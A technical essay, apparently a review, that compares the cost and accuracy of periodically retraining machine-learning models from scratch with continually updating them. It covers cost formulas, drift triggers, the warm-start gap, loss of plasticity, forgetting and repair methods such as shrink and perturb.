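Three applications that Tian and colleagues built in 2018 give a rough idea of the effort that continual updating takes. The applications recommended friends, tracked topics on Twitter and predicted ad clicks. The code that fed in new data and triggered the updates took 211, 377 and 558 lines, while the code for the updating itself took 41, 56 and 44. Lines of code are a crude measure, and scheduled retraining would need some of the same code. The researchers then moved the common parts into a shared platform of 4,000 lines, after which they could add each application in tens of lines. Building such a platform is easier to justify for a company with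 a hundred models than for a company with one.

Let C be the yearly cost of computation for retraining from scratch, s the share of it that updating saves, H the extra hours of engineering a year and w the cost of an hour. Updating is cheaper when

sC > wH

If updating takes 200 extra hours a year at $100 an hour, it adds $20,000 a year. The best result from Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars was a 2.7-fold reduction, so s is set at 63 percent. The table applies these figures to the electricity forecasters' daily retraining and to a model that needs 10,000 GPU-days for each monthly run, at $3 per GPU-hour.

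| Model | Computation per year, from scratch | Saving from updating | Saving minus engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price forecaster | $100 | $63 | −$19,937 |
| Break-even model | $31,800 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Very large model | $8.6 million | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |

The break-even model uses about 880 GPU-hours in each monthly run, or four and a half days on a machine with eight GPUs. The hourly rate and the 200 hours are assumptions, but the conclusions at either end of the table don't depend much on them. The electricity company would lose money if updating took even one extra hour of an engineer's time a year, while the owner of the very large model could hire two full-time engineers to handle updating and still save about $5 million.

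Between those extremes, the better choice depends heavily on s. If updating saved only 20 percent of the computation, the break-even point would rise to $100,000 a year. The number of engineers also matters. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later interview study, lists it with computation and training time among the factors that determine the best retraining schedule.

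The formula assumes that both methods deliver equally fresh models, which isn't possible when the data change very quickly. In the friend-recommendation test by Tian and colleagues, ranking quality fell by about 10 percent within an hour without updates, and retraining from scratch took orders of magnitude longer than updating. They retrained on all the available data, so using only recent data would have narrowed the gap. But if retraining takes longer than the model stays accurate, the company will have to update its model even if the engineering costs more than the computation it saves.

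## The case for retraining less often

A third view is that companies waste more computation by retraining too often than by starting from random weights. A company that retrains monthly instead of weekly eliminates about three-quarters of its training runs. It only has to change a setting in a scheduler, whereas updating an existing model takes extra engineering. The model in service will be older, though, so the argument depends on how much worse a model performs when it is an extra week or month old.

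### The best replacement period

Suppose each retraining costs C, including engineers' time and testing as well as computation. As the new model ages, its predictions become worse than a fresh model's would be, and the company loses money at a rate that rises by d for each unit of age. Over a replacement period τ, the loss rate climbs in a straight line from zero to dτ, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, dτ²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining and dividing by τ gives the average cost per unit of time:

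C/τ + dτ/2

Longer periods reduce the first term and increase the second. The slope of the sum, −C/τ² + d/2, is zero when

τ = √(2C/d)

At that point the two terms are equal and the total cost is √(2Cd).

In an invented example, a retraining costs $8,000 and the monthly loss from staleness grows by $1,000 with each month of the model's age. The best retraining period is then √16 = 4 months. On average, the company spends $2,000 a month on retraining and loses $2,000 a month to staleness, for a total of $4,000 a month.

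If the company finds a way to update its model for $2,000 with the same accuracy, the best period between updates falls to two months and the total cost to $2,000 a month. Each update costs a quarter as much as before, but spending on training only halves, because the company trains twice as often. The rest of the saving comes from having fresher models.

The next table compares a better schedule with cheaper updates for a company that currently retrains from scratch every month. It shows total monthly costs for a model that ages quickly and one that ages slowly.

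| Policy | Loss rate rises by $1,000 a month per month of age | Loss rate rises by $100 a month per month of age |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, monthly | $8,500 | $8,050 |
| Cheaper updates, monthly | $2,500 | $2,050 |
| From scratch, best schedule | $4,000 (every 4 months) | $1,265 (every 12.6 months) |
| Cheaper updates, best schedule | $2,000 (every 2 months) | $632 (every 6.3 months) |

Cheaper updates save more than a better schedule for the model that ages quickly, but less for the one that ages slowly. The two changes save the same amount when d is about $290, so the third view is right only if models age slowly relative to the cost of retraining.

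A rough estimate of d is good enough, because a period twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25 percent. You can also work backwards from an existing schedule to the d that would justify it. The electricity forecasters who spend about $100 a year on daily retraining pay roughly 27 cents each time. Ignoring staff costs, daily retraining is their best choice if each day of model age adds 55 cents to their daily losses. A company that trades a lot of electricity would easily lose that much, so it has little reason to retrain less often.

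### Evidence from retail forecasting

The best evidence that models can lose accuracy slowly comes from retail sales forecasting. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models on daily sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers. The models were linear regression, four types of decision-tree model and five neural networks. All were "global", meaning that a single model learns from the sales of every product at once.

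Zanotti tested the models on a year of sales under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to a single training run at the start of the year. Each retraining used all the data gathered up to that point.

For forecasts of a single number, such as next Friday's sales, the retraining schedule made almost no difference to accuracy. Except for CatBoost, a decision-tree model, models that weren't retrained all year had errors less than 5 percent higher than the same models retrained weekly. On the online retailers' data, less frequent retraining often slightly improved accuracy.

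Forecasts of a range of likely sales, which shops use to decide how much spare stock to hold, lost accuracy faster without retraining. On the Walmart data, their error rose steadily, by up to 5 or 6 percent, as retraining became less frequent. Still, retraining every month or two was not significantly worse than retraining every week.

To estimate the savings, Zanotti scaled up the measured computing times to a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores that pays $3.50 an hour for cloud computing. With daily data, the average bill fell from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to $250,000 with none. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining saved almost 75 percent for the linear and tree models but could save less than 30 percent for the neural networks, probably because the bills include the cost of producing the forecasts, which a retailer pays however often it retrains.

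Combining several models makes frequent retraining more expensive. *The cost of ensembling* averages the forecasts of two to five of these models. On the Walmart data, the mean cost was about $2.25 million with weekly retraining and $500,000 with none. Without retraining, the error of single-number forecasts rose by less than 2 percent.

Planners also want stable forecasts. If Tuesday's forecast for Christmas week is very different from Monday's, a shop may have to change its orders. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) measured these changes and added 2,557 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. Single-number forecasts were generally as stable or more stable when models were retrained less often. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every eight weeks for weekly data, and estimates that retraining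 less often could cut costs by up to 75 percent.

The result was different for models fitted to one series at a time. With exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives more weight to recent values, retraining less often made forecasts more stable but less accurate. Companies like ING, which trains a separate model for each series, may therefore not be able to wait as long as a retailer with one global model. Both studies also used fairly stable data. Zanotti assumed that no strong drift occurred, so the results offer little evidence about what happens when customers suddenly change their habits.

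### Retraining when it looks worthwhile

The formula assumes that a model declines steadily, but some models work well for months and then suddenly fail. Suppose sudden changes in the market occur at random, once every 20 months on average, and each costs the company $20,000 a month until it retrains the model. The expected monthly loss still rises by $1,000 for each month of the model's age, so the best fixed period is still four months, at a cost of $4,000 a month.

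A company that noticed each change and replaced its model within a month would do much better. Every 20 months or so, it would pay $8,000 for retraining and lose $20,000 to bad predictions, an average of $1,400 a month. But each false alarm would also cost $8,000, and about one every three months would cancel the advantage.

Setting a trigger therefore means weighing the risk of retraining unnecessarily against the risk of waiting. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) recommends retraining when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. In one of Katz's examples, an unnecessary retraining costs a company about $1,000 and an outdated model costs it $500 a day. If the model would otherwise stay in service for ten days, keeping an outdated one would cost $5,000, so the company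 should retrain once the probability passes 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent.

Not every change in the data makes a model less useful. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures staleness by expected errors on the queries that users send. A bank's model for business loans can be badly out of date without causing any errors if every current applicant wants a mortgage. A model can also become worse in practice when the underlying data stay the same, because users start asking about cases it never handled well.

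Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, go further and forecast how accurate future models will be. Their method works like this:

1. Test a handful of past models on each later batch of data and record their error rates.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them, and the amount of change in the data.
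3. Forecast the error rates of the current model and of models that the company could train in future, with a range of uncertainty for each.
4. Estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of waiting. To be cautious, use a high estimate for both, which the true cost should exceed only 5 percent of the time.
5. Retrain if that option costs less, then repeat the process in the next period with the new results.

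The method needs a cost ratio, α, which is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.1, one retraining costs as much as getting a tenth of the period's predictions wrong.

Regol and colleagues tested the method on five real datasets and two artificial ones, over a range of cost ratios. The method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven. On the seventh, a dataset of flight delays, it did slightly worse than CARA, an earlier method that also weighs the cost of retraining against staleness. Its total cost was 18 percent lower than the best alternative's on wildlife photographs, but less than 0.1 percent lower on restaurant reviews.

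For one dataset, the task was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. When retraining was cheap (α = 0.1), the ideal schedule, which the researchers calculated with hindsight, retrained 5.6 times on average and was 83 percent accurate. The forecasting method retrained only 2.5 times and was 75 percent accurate. When retraining was expensive (α = 0.9), the ideal schedule never retrained and the method almost never did. So a company can also lose money by retraining too rarely when retraining is cheap, even if it uses a sophisticated method.

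The researchers also proved an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the ideal schedule. Over T periods, the limit is

T − √(α/L)

where L is the most that training one period later can change a model's error rate. With ten periods, α = 0.5 and L = 0.004, the square root is about 11, so the limit is below zero and the company shouldn't retrain at all. The difficulty is estimating L, since the researchers say general bounds on it are too loose to help.

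### Triggers compared with a fixed schedule

Many companies use simpler triggers. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues replaced ING's monthly retraining with a drift detector that compares the latest two weeks of each series with an eight-week reference period. The detector uses properties such as the variance and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, but not the forecast errors. If it signalled drift, they retrained the model at the end of that week.

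The detector cut the number of retrainings by 50 to 67 percent. The average error fell on seven of the 16 series, stayed the same on one and rose on eight, mostly by small amounts. The exception was the memory forecast for one machine, where the error was 19 percent higher than with monthly retraining. That machine's data had short, sudden changes, and the detector probably missed some of them because it stopped working after each alarm while it collected a new reference period. The researchers suggest keeping monthly retraining for series like this one.

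The ING experiment doesn't show whether the detector picked good moments to retrain or whether retraining every two or three months would have worked as well. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) makes that comparison on 47,982 monthly series. It examines when to choose a new form of exponential smoothing, such as one with a seasonal pattern, so it is only indirect evidence about when to retrain a model's weights.

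A simple trigger based on forecast errors was as accurate, at the main forecasting distance, as choosing the model form again every month. But it did no better than a fixed schedule that made the same number of choices, nine per series. A more elaborate trigger, which compared the current form with the rest of a set of twelve, beat its matching schedule. The gain was small, at 0.4 percent in one version for forecasts 18 months ahead. On series this stable, most of the saving comes from choosing less often, which a fixed schedule can also achieve.

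*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared schedules and triggers under much stronger drift, in 3,933 simulated runs. Some runs used artificial streams of 10,000 examples, with drift starting halfway through. The drift was abrupt, gradual or recurring, and in the recurring case the correct answers switched between two patterns every 1,000 examples. Other runs used real records of network attacks and loan defaults. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model kept making predictions while each new one was in training or awaiting release.

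Dasari compared three retraining policies with never retraining. The first retrained on a fixed schedule, and the second when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The third used ADWIN, a drift detector that raises an alarm when the error rates in two parts of the recent record differ by more than chance would explain.

In half of the comparison, the model's weights were also adjusted slightly after every example. With these updates, the choice of retraining policy had no practical effect. On each dataset, the average accuracy of every policy was within 1.3 percentage points of never retraining. On the loan data, retraining on a fixed schedule did slightly worse than never retraining, because each new model was trained only on a few recent examples and lacked what the old one had learned.

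The retraining policy mattered a great deal when the weights were frozen between retrainings. The table shows average accuracy on the artificial data after drift began.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

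The fixed schedule clearly beat both triggers under abrupt and gradual drift. It lost under recurring drift, probably because its retrainings coincided with the switches only by luck. However, it trailed the error-threshold trigger by only 4 points there, a difference that could be due to chance.

The triggers did badly because they used their retraining budgets poorly. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used 66 to 77 percent of its budget before the drift began. Under gradual drift, the error rate never rose sharply enough to set off the drift detector reliably, and the detector used only 30 percent of its budget. These failures depend partly on Dasari's fixed budget. A company that could pay for another retraining after a false alarm would lose some money but could still respond to the real change.

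A fixed schedule can also fail if training and releasing a model takes longer than the interval between retrainings. With 20 retrainings, the schedule called for one every 500 examples, but in the slower setting, 520 examples arrived while each model was being trained and released. Since a new retraining couldn't start until the last one had finished, the system skipped every other one and completed only about ten. Engineers can avoid this by making the interval longer than the total time for training and release.

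The simulations only partly support retraining less often. They favour a simple fixed schedule over triggers, but updating the model after every example helped more than any schedule. On the artificial data, accuracy was about 77 percent with these updates and 66 percent with the fixed schedule and frozen weights. The figures were 96 and 84 percent on the network data, and there was little difference on the loan data.

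Two features of the experiment made updating easier than it often is. Dasari used a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, and a deep neural network may behave differently. The model also received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a real lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

### Where infrequent retraining fails

Retraining less often is a bad idea when the data change quickly. Monthly retraining would be useless for Tian and colleagues' friend recommender, which went stale within an hour. Katz notes that systems for ad bidding, recommendations and trading sometimes update on every batch of data. Engineers then have to decide how much the model should learn from each observation, rather than when to retrain it.

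New items and users make a model stale even if existing users never change their habits. Many recommendation systems learn separate weights for each item and each user. An item that arrives the day after training has no trained weights, so the system can't recommend it properly until the next retraining. Suppose the share of views going to items added since the last retraining grows by 2 percentage points each week. That share averages 1 percent with weekly retraining and 8 percent with retraining every eight weeks.

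Zanotti's retail results can't show how serious this problem is, because the study left out products with less than two years of daily sales or three years of weekly sales. A fashion retailer that replaces most of its range every season should therefore be wary of these results. It could rely less on separate weights for each item by describing items by category, price and material, or train only the new items' weights between full retrainings.

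Retraining from scratch less often also weakens two of its safeguards. If the electricity company replaced its network quarterly instead of monthly, deleted meter readings could influence the network for up to three months instead of one, and unnoticed wrong prices could do so for up to 15 months instead of 13.

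## Whether a network trained further learns as well as a new one

A company can avoid the cost of starting from random weights only if last month's weights are a good starting point, and they might not be for three reasons. A network that continues from old weights can end up less accurate than a new one trained on the same data, which is known as the warm-start gap. After a long series of updates, it can lose plasticity, meaning that it learns new material poorly. It can also forget old material if it never trains on the old data again. Keeping the old data prevents only forgetting, so a company that stores its whole training window can still have the other two problems.

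### The warm-start gap

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, divided the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, into two random halves. One network, the warm-started one, trained on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves. Another started from random weights and trained on both halves from the beginning. Both fit the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on images it hadn't seen.

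The table shows accuracy on unseen images for models trained with Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network, and SVHN is a collection of house number photos.

| Model and dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
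| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Drift can't explain the gap, because both halves of the data came from the same collection. Logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers, was hardly affected. Its error has only one minimum, so training moves toward the same solution from any starting point.

A few passes over the first half were enough to produce a gap, and the gap was larger when the first portion of data was smaller. The electricity company's successive windows share eleven-twelfths of their data, so it may lose only a little accuracy at each update. Those losses may still add up, because when Ash and Adams supplied the images 1,000 at a time and continued from the previous weights each time, the gap widened as more images arrived.

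They also tried every combination of four batch sizes (the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights) and three learning rates (the size of each adjustment). Some warm-started networks became as accurate as the new ones, but they took about as long to train, so warm-starting saved no computation. Their final weights were very different from their starting weights, so they had apparently caught up by discarding what they had learned before.

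Ash and Adams used fairly basic training. They didn't train on shifted or mirrored copies of the images or lower the learning rate during training, and 78 percent is a poor score on CIFAR-10. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars used both techniques, and plain continued training on CIFAR-100 was still less accurate than starting again. In their 2023 review, Verwimp and colleagues wrote that it is debated whether the gap appears on larger datasets.

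Ash and Adams suggest that the gap comes from an imbalance between old and new examples. The network already fits the old ones, so they produce only small corrections to the weights, while the new ones produce large corrections. A network with random weights doesn't fit any of the examples yet, so old and new ones produce corrections of similar size at first.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose that a warm-started network fits new examples using the features it already has, when it ought to develop better ones. They connect this with "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later learns the general rule. In both cases, they argue, the network needs large enough changes relative to the size of its weights. They call this ratio the effective learning rate. With Adam it is

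η / ‖θ‖

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Engineers usually lower η during training, while the weights tend to grow, so the ratio falls for two reasons. By the time new data arrive, the network is making only tiny relative changes.

To test this, they trained networks on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for 70 more. When they kept the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, the final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network had started with. Raising the learning rate while letting the weights grow worked less well. This is good evidence that the gap comes partly from how people continue training and isn't permanent damage. But the second phase was as long as the first, so the experiment shows how to recover accuracy, but not that a company would save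 computation.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that still learns well after one warm start might learn worse after hundreds. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning ImageNet into a long sequence of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, by making 250 passes over 600 training images of each. It was then tested on 200 other images before moving on to a new pair. Between tasks, the researchers reset the output layer and kept the other weights.

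The later pairs were no harder than the earlier ones, and each test covered only the current pair. A falling score therefore meant that the network was learning new pairs less well, regardless of whether it had forgotten old ones. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

A model updated monthly would take 167 years to reach 2,000 updates, although one updated daily would take only five and a half. The tasks were also largely unrelated, whereas this month's electricity prices closely resemble last month's.

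A second experiment is closer to business practice. The researchers gave a network five categories of CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they trained it for 200 epochs on all the images so far and compared it with a network trained from scratch. Carrying the weights over improved accuracy at first, but began to reduce it after 40 categories, or eight stages. With all 100 categories, the updated network's accuracy was 5 percent lower than the new one's. A company that updates monthly would reach eight stages in under a year, so this result is more worrying than the one from 2,000 tasks.

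Dohare and colleagues looked inside networks that had trained on hundreds of versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They found three changes:

- Up to a quarter of the hidden units, the small calculators that make up each layer, had died. A dead unit outputs zero for every example, so its incoming weights receive no corrections.
- The weights had grown, which often slows learning.
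- Many of the remaining units had become redundant, leaving the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

Several standard training tools made the problem worse, including Adam and dropout, which switches off random units during training. None of the three changes explained the result for dropout, so it must have other causes.

### The search for a cause

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks made only of linear layers don't lose plasticity, which suggests that nonlinearity is part of the cause. But networks need nonlinearity to represent complicated relations, so removing it doesn't solve the problem.

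Engineers would like a measurement that warns them when a network is losing plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that some popular ones can fail. They define trainability as the share of the error on a new task that k more training steps remove:

gain = (L₀ − Lₖ) / L₀

where L₀ is the error before those steps and Lₖ the error after them. They then construct a network that represents n inputs using n − 2 independent features. If n is 100, it has 98 of a possible 100, which looks healthy. But the correct answers for the new task depend entirely on the two missing features, so the gain stays at zero however long the network trains. A wide enough network with suitable random weights will very probably remove nearly all the error in one step.

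The example is artificial, but it shows that no measurement that ignores the correct answers can guarantee that a network will learn. Wang and colleagues propose a measurement that uses the correct answers, based on how strong and reliable the corrections to the weights are. It was better at ranking saved networks by trainability, though only on small benchmark problems.

### Whether large language models lose plasticity

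Most of these networks were tiny by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

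Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size increases T by about 77 percent, so size has diminishing returns. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion.

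Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, so some released models may already be past that point. However, this extrapolates the formula to models more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment.

The effect was also fairly small. The researchers compared each model with itself after one cycle, but a company needs a comparison with a new network. They didn't show that a network with random weights would have learned Vietnamese better, and a model already trained on eight languages might well keep an advantage for a long time.

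Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language weren't necessary for the decline. The largest of the three took longer to fall below its starting point, 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

The researchers looked for the internal changes that Dohare's group had found, but none consistently accompanied the decline in learning. In a model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles after the decline began. In a model with 12 million, the share of nearly inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, though learning kept getting worse.

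Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a public model with a billion weights. They trained copies saved at different points in its original training to follow instructions, then tested how well each did so. The copy that had originally trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the copy from 2.3 trillion, even though it had been the better model before this extra training. Models with seven billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

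Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as loss of plasticity, but some of it looks more like forgetting. Springer's group found that, in smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. Long training seems to make a model's existing abilities fragile, so later training disturbs them more. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to handle images, the longer its original training had been, the better it scored on the new task and the more of its older abilities it lost.

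### Forgetting

Forgetting has a simpler cause. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of examples. The network uses the same weights for older examples, so these changes can make its answers to them worse, and nothing counteracts this if the batch contains no older examples.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, then trained it only on adding two, and it soon got the earlier sums wrong. In a modern equivalent, the ImageNet experiment by Bouvier's group, accuracy collapsed when the classifier trained only on new categories.

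A model with one weight shows both the problem and the limits of the usual remedy. Suppose it predicts the electricity price by multiplying the gas price by w. The right value of w is 2 in the old data and 4 in the new data. Training on the new data alone moves w to 4 and ruins the model's fit to the old data. If the company replays one old example for every new one, and the gas prices are similar in both periods, training minimises

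(w − 2)² + (w − 4)²

which gives w = 3, a poor fit to both. A larger network could learn both relations if its other inputs showed which one applied. But if the market has changed for good, 4 is simply the right answer, and replay makes the forecasts worse.

Large models forget too. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which language models lost specialist knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension over successive rounds of instruction training. Between one and seven billion weights, larger models lost more. This counts against Verwimp and colleagues' suggestion that large models might forget less because new tasks require relatively small changes.

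Some of the loss may be less serious than it looks. Hou's group also describe research showing that a model can keep its knowledge but stop applying it correctly to the task, which a little further training can fix. Freezing the lowest layers of the network largely prevented the problem.

### Repairs

The repair that Ash and Adams proposed, "shrink and perturb", moves the old weights part of the way back towards a fresh start before each new round of training:

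θ_start = α·θ_old + β·θ_random

This is an ordinary warm start when α = 1 and β = 0, and training from scratch when α = 0 and β = 1. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars used α = 0.4 and β = 0.001, so an old weight of 0.5 would become 0.2 plus a tiny random amount.

Shrinking makes the network less confident without necessarily changing its answers. In a simple network with L layers, it multiplies the final scores by α^L. Suppose a three-layer network scores "cat" 5 points above "house", giving it 99.3 percent confidence in "cat". With α = 0.6, the lead falls to 5 × 0.6³ = 1.08 points and the confidence to about 75 percent. The answer is still "cat", but old examples produce noticeable corrections again, so their influence is balanced against that of the new ones.

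When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, multiplying the old weights by α = 0.6 and adding a little noise gave the same accuracy as training from scratch in much less time. In the CIFAR-100 test by Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, the method was both faster and more accurate than training from scratch.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, avoid having to choose α and β. For each matrix of weights W, they calculate the closest matrix whose columns are at right angles to one another and have length one:

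W_new = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This preserves as much of the old matrix as possible while restoring a useful property of good random weights, that they don't favour some directions over others. The calculation adds less than 1 percent to training time. In tests where the training data grew in ten stages from 10 to 100 percent of a dataset, the method clearly beat shrink and perturb on two image collections and roughly matched the best alternatives on a third.

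Another approach is to stop the weights from drifting too far in the first place. In 2023 Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, who also helped write the critique of periodic retraining, proposed adding a penalty to the error that training minimises:

L + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the network's original random weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.01, a network that continued training on CIFAR-100 did better than one trained from scratch with the same penalty, according to Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars.

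Weight decay, which most developers of language models already use, pulls the weights towards zero. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with up to four billion weights and found that models learned later tasks better if their original training had used more than the usual setting of 0.1. One model had the lowest error in its original training at 0.1 but did best on later reasoning tasks at 0.3. A developer who picks the setting by looking only at the first stage may therefore produce a less adaptable model. The experiments covered only one round of later training, so they don't show what happens after many.

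Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to replace worn-out parts of a network while it trains. After each ordinary training step, the procedure is:

1. Update a usefulness score u for every hidden unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Exclude units that the procedure has reset recently, since they haven't had time to become useful.
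3. At a very low rate, pick the unit with the lowest score and give it new random incoming weights.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't immediately disturb the network's answers.

This replaced about one unit every 200 steps in the 512-unit last hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 network. It eliminated the 5 percent disadvantage compared with training from scratch.

Han, Park and colleagues got much worse results in their image tests, where continual backpropagation and two similar methods performed poorly overall. They argue that keeping a network able to fit new training data does little to improve its accuracy on unseen data. But Dohare's group also measured accuracy on unseen images, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. The performance of continual backpropagation may depend heavily on its settings or on how the data arrive.

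The next table sets out which problem each repair mainly addresses and what it costs.

| Repair | Main problem addressed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | Warm-start gap, and loss of plasticity in some tests | Two settings to choose; longer training than a plain warm start |
| FIRE | Warm-start gap | Under 1% more training time; tested only with old data available |
| Penalty towards initial weights | Loss of plasticity | A stored copy of the initial weights; slower learning in some tests |
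| Continual backpropagation | Loss of plasticity | A score for every unit; extra settings to choose |
| Raising the learning rate again | Warm-start gap | Risk of unstable training; the rate must come down again afterwards |
| Replay | Forgetting | Storage, and computation on old examples |

These methods, except for replay, do little to restore knowledge of data the company has deleted. Shrinking or resetting weights can even speed up forgetting, so a company that wants to keep old knowledge may also need replay.

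### What a fresh start avoids

Periodic retraining from scratch avoids the warm-start gap because each network starts from new random weights. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it also prevents loss of plasticity from building up over the years, since the electricity company's sixtieth network starts with the same kind of weights as its first. Each network has to learn only during its own training run, after which the company freezes it. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent forgetting, because each new network isn't trained on data from before its window.

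Old weights are sometimes a better starting point than random ones, however. Ash and Adams trained a network on one image collection and then on varying amounts of another. Old weights often helped when the second collection was small, but random weights often gave better results when it was large, and the size at which this changed was hard to predict. The electricity company has only about 365 data pairs in its window, so old weights may help.

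Han, Park and colleagues found a similar advantage in a small language model, which they trained on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web pages. Resetting all its weights before the second stage gave worse results than continuing to train it, even though the continued model had lost some plasticity.

None of these experiments followed a deployed model through years of updates. Most either changed the task suddenly or used data that didn't change at all, whereas business data usually drift while keeping much of their structure. Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity under slow, continual change, but in a network with only five hidden units. Netflix and WeChat both continue training from earlier checkpoints, which suggests that their updated models work well enough, but doesn't show whether new ones would work better.

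A company could check whether the network it keeps updating still learns as well as a new one by training a new network once a year and comparing the two networks' forecasts for the following month. That would take one training run from scratch a year instead of twelve. If the updated network's forecasts were worse, the company would already have a replacement.

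## How much computation updating saves in vision and recommendation systems

Reported savings from updating a model reach a factor of 45, but updating sometimes takes more computation than retraining. Part of this variation is real, but much of it comes from how researchers measure the savings. Some updated models take less computation but are also less accurate. Many studies compare updating with retraining on the full history, the baseline that takes more computation. Almost all of them leave out some of the computation that updating requires, such as training the old model.

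### Methods that cost more than retraining

Continual learning research studies how to keep training a network without making it forget what it has learned. Its methods appeared to need a lot of computation when researchers began to measure it. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, compared methods that learn ImageNet's thousand categories in ten batches of 100. They counted one update each time a method adjusted the network for one image, and left out the first batch. They treated an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses, as Bouvier and colleagues did.

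| Method | Updates (millions) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training once on all the images | 115 | 89.1% |
| iCaRL | 80 | 44.0% |
| BiC | 120 | 73.2% |
| WA | 133 | 81.1% |
| DER, unpruned | 213 | 82.9% |
| REMIND | 59 | 79.4% |

iCaRL, BiC and WA train the whole network on the new images and a stock of 20,000 old ones. DER adds another network for each batch of categories. REMIND freezes the early layers and replays compressed features of old images. DER needed almost twice as many updates as training from scratch and was still six points less accurate.

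However, the first row of the table is a single training run, after all ten batches have arrived. A company that wanted a usable model after every batch would have to retrain nine times, on two batches, then three, and so on up to ten. With the same number of passes, that would take 115.3 × 54/10 = 623 million updates, about three times as many as DER and more than ten times as many as REMIND. All these methods use less computation than repeated retraining on the full history, but their accuracy is at least six points lower.

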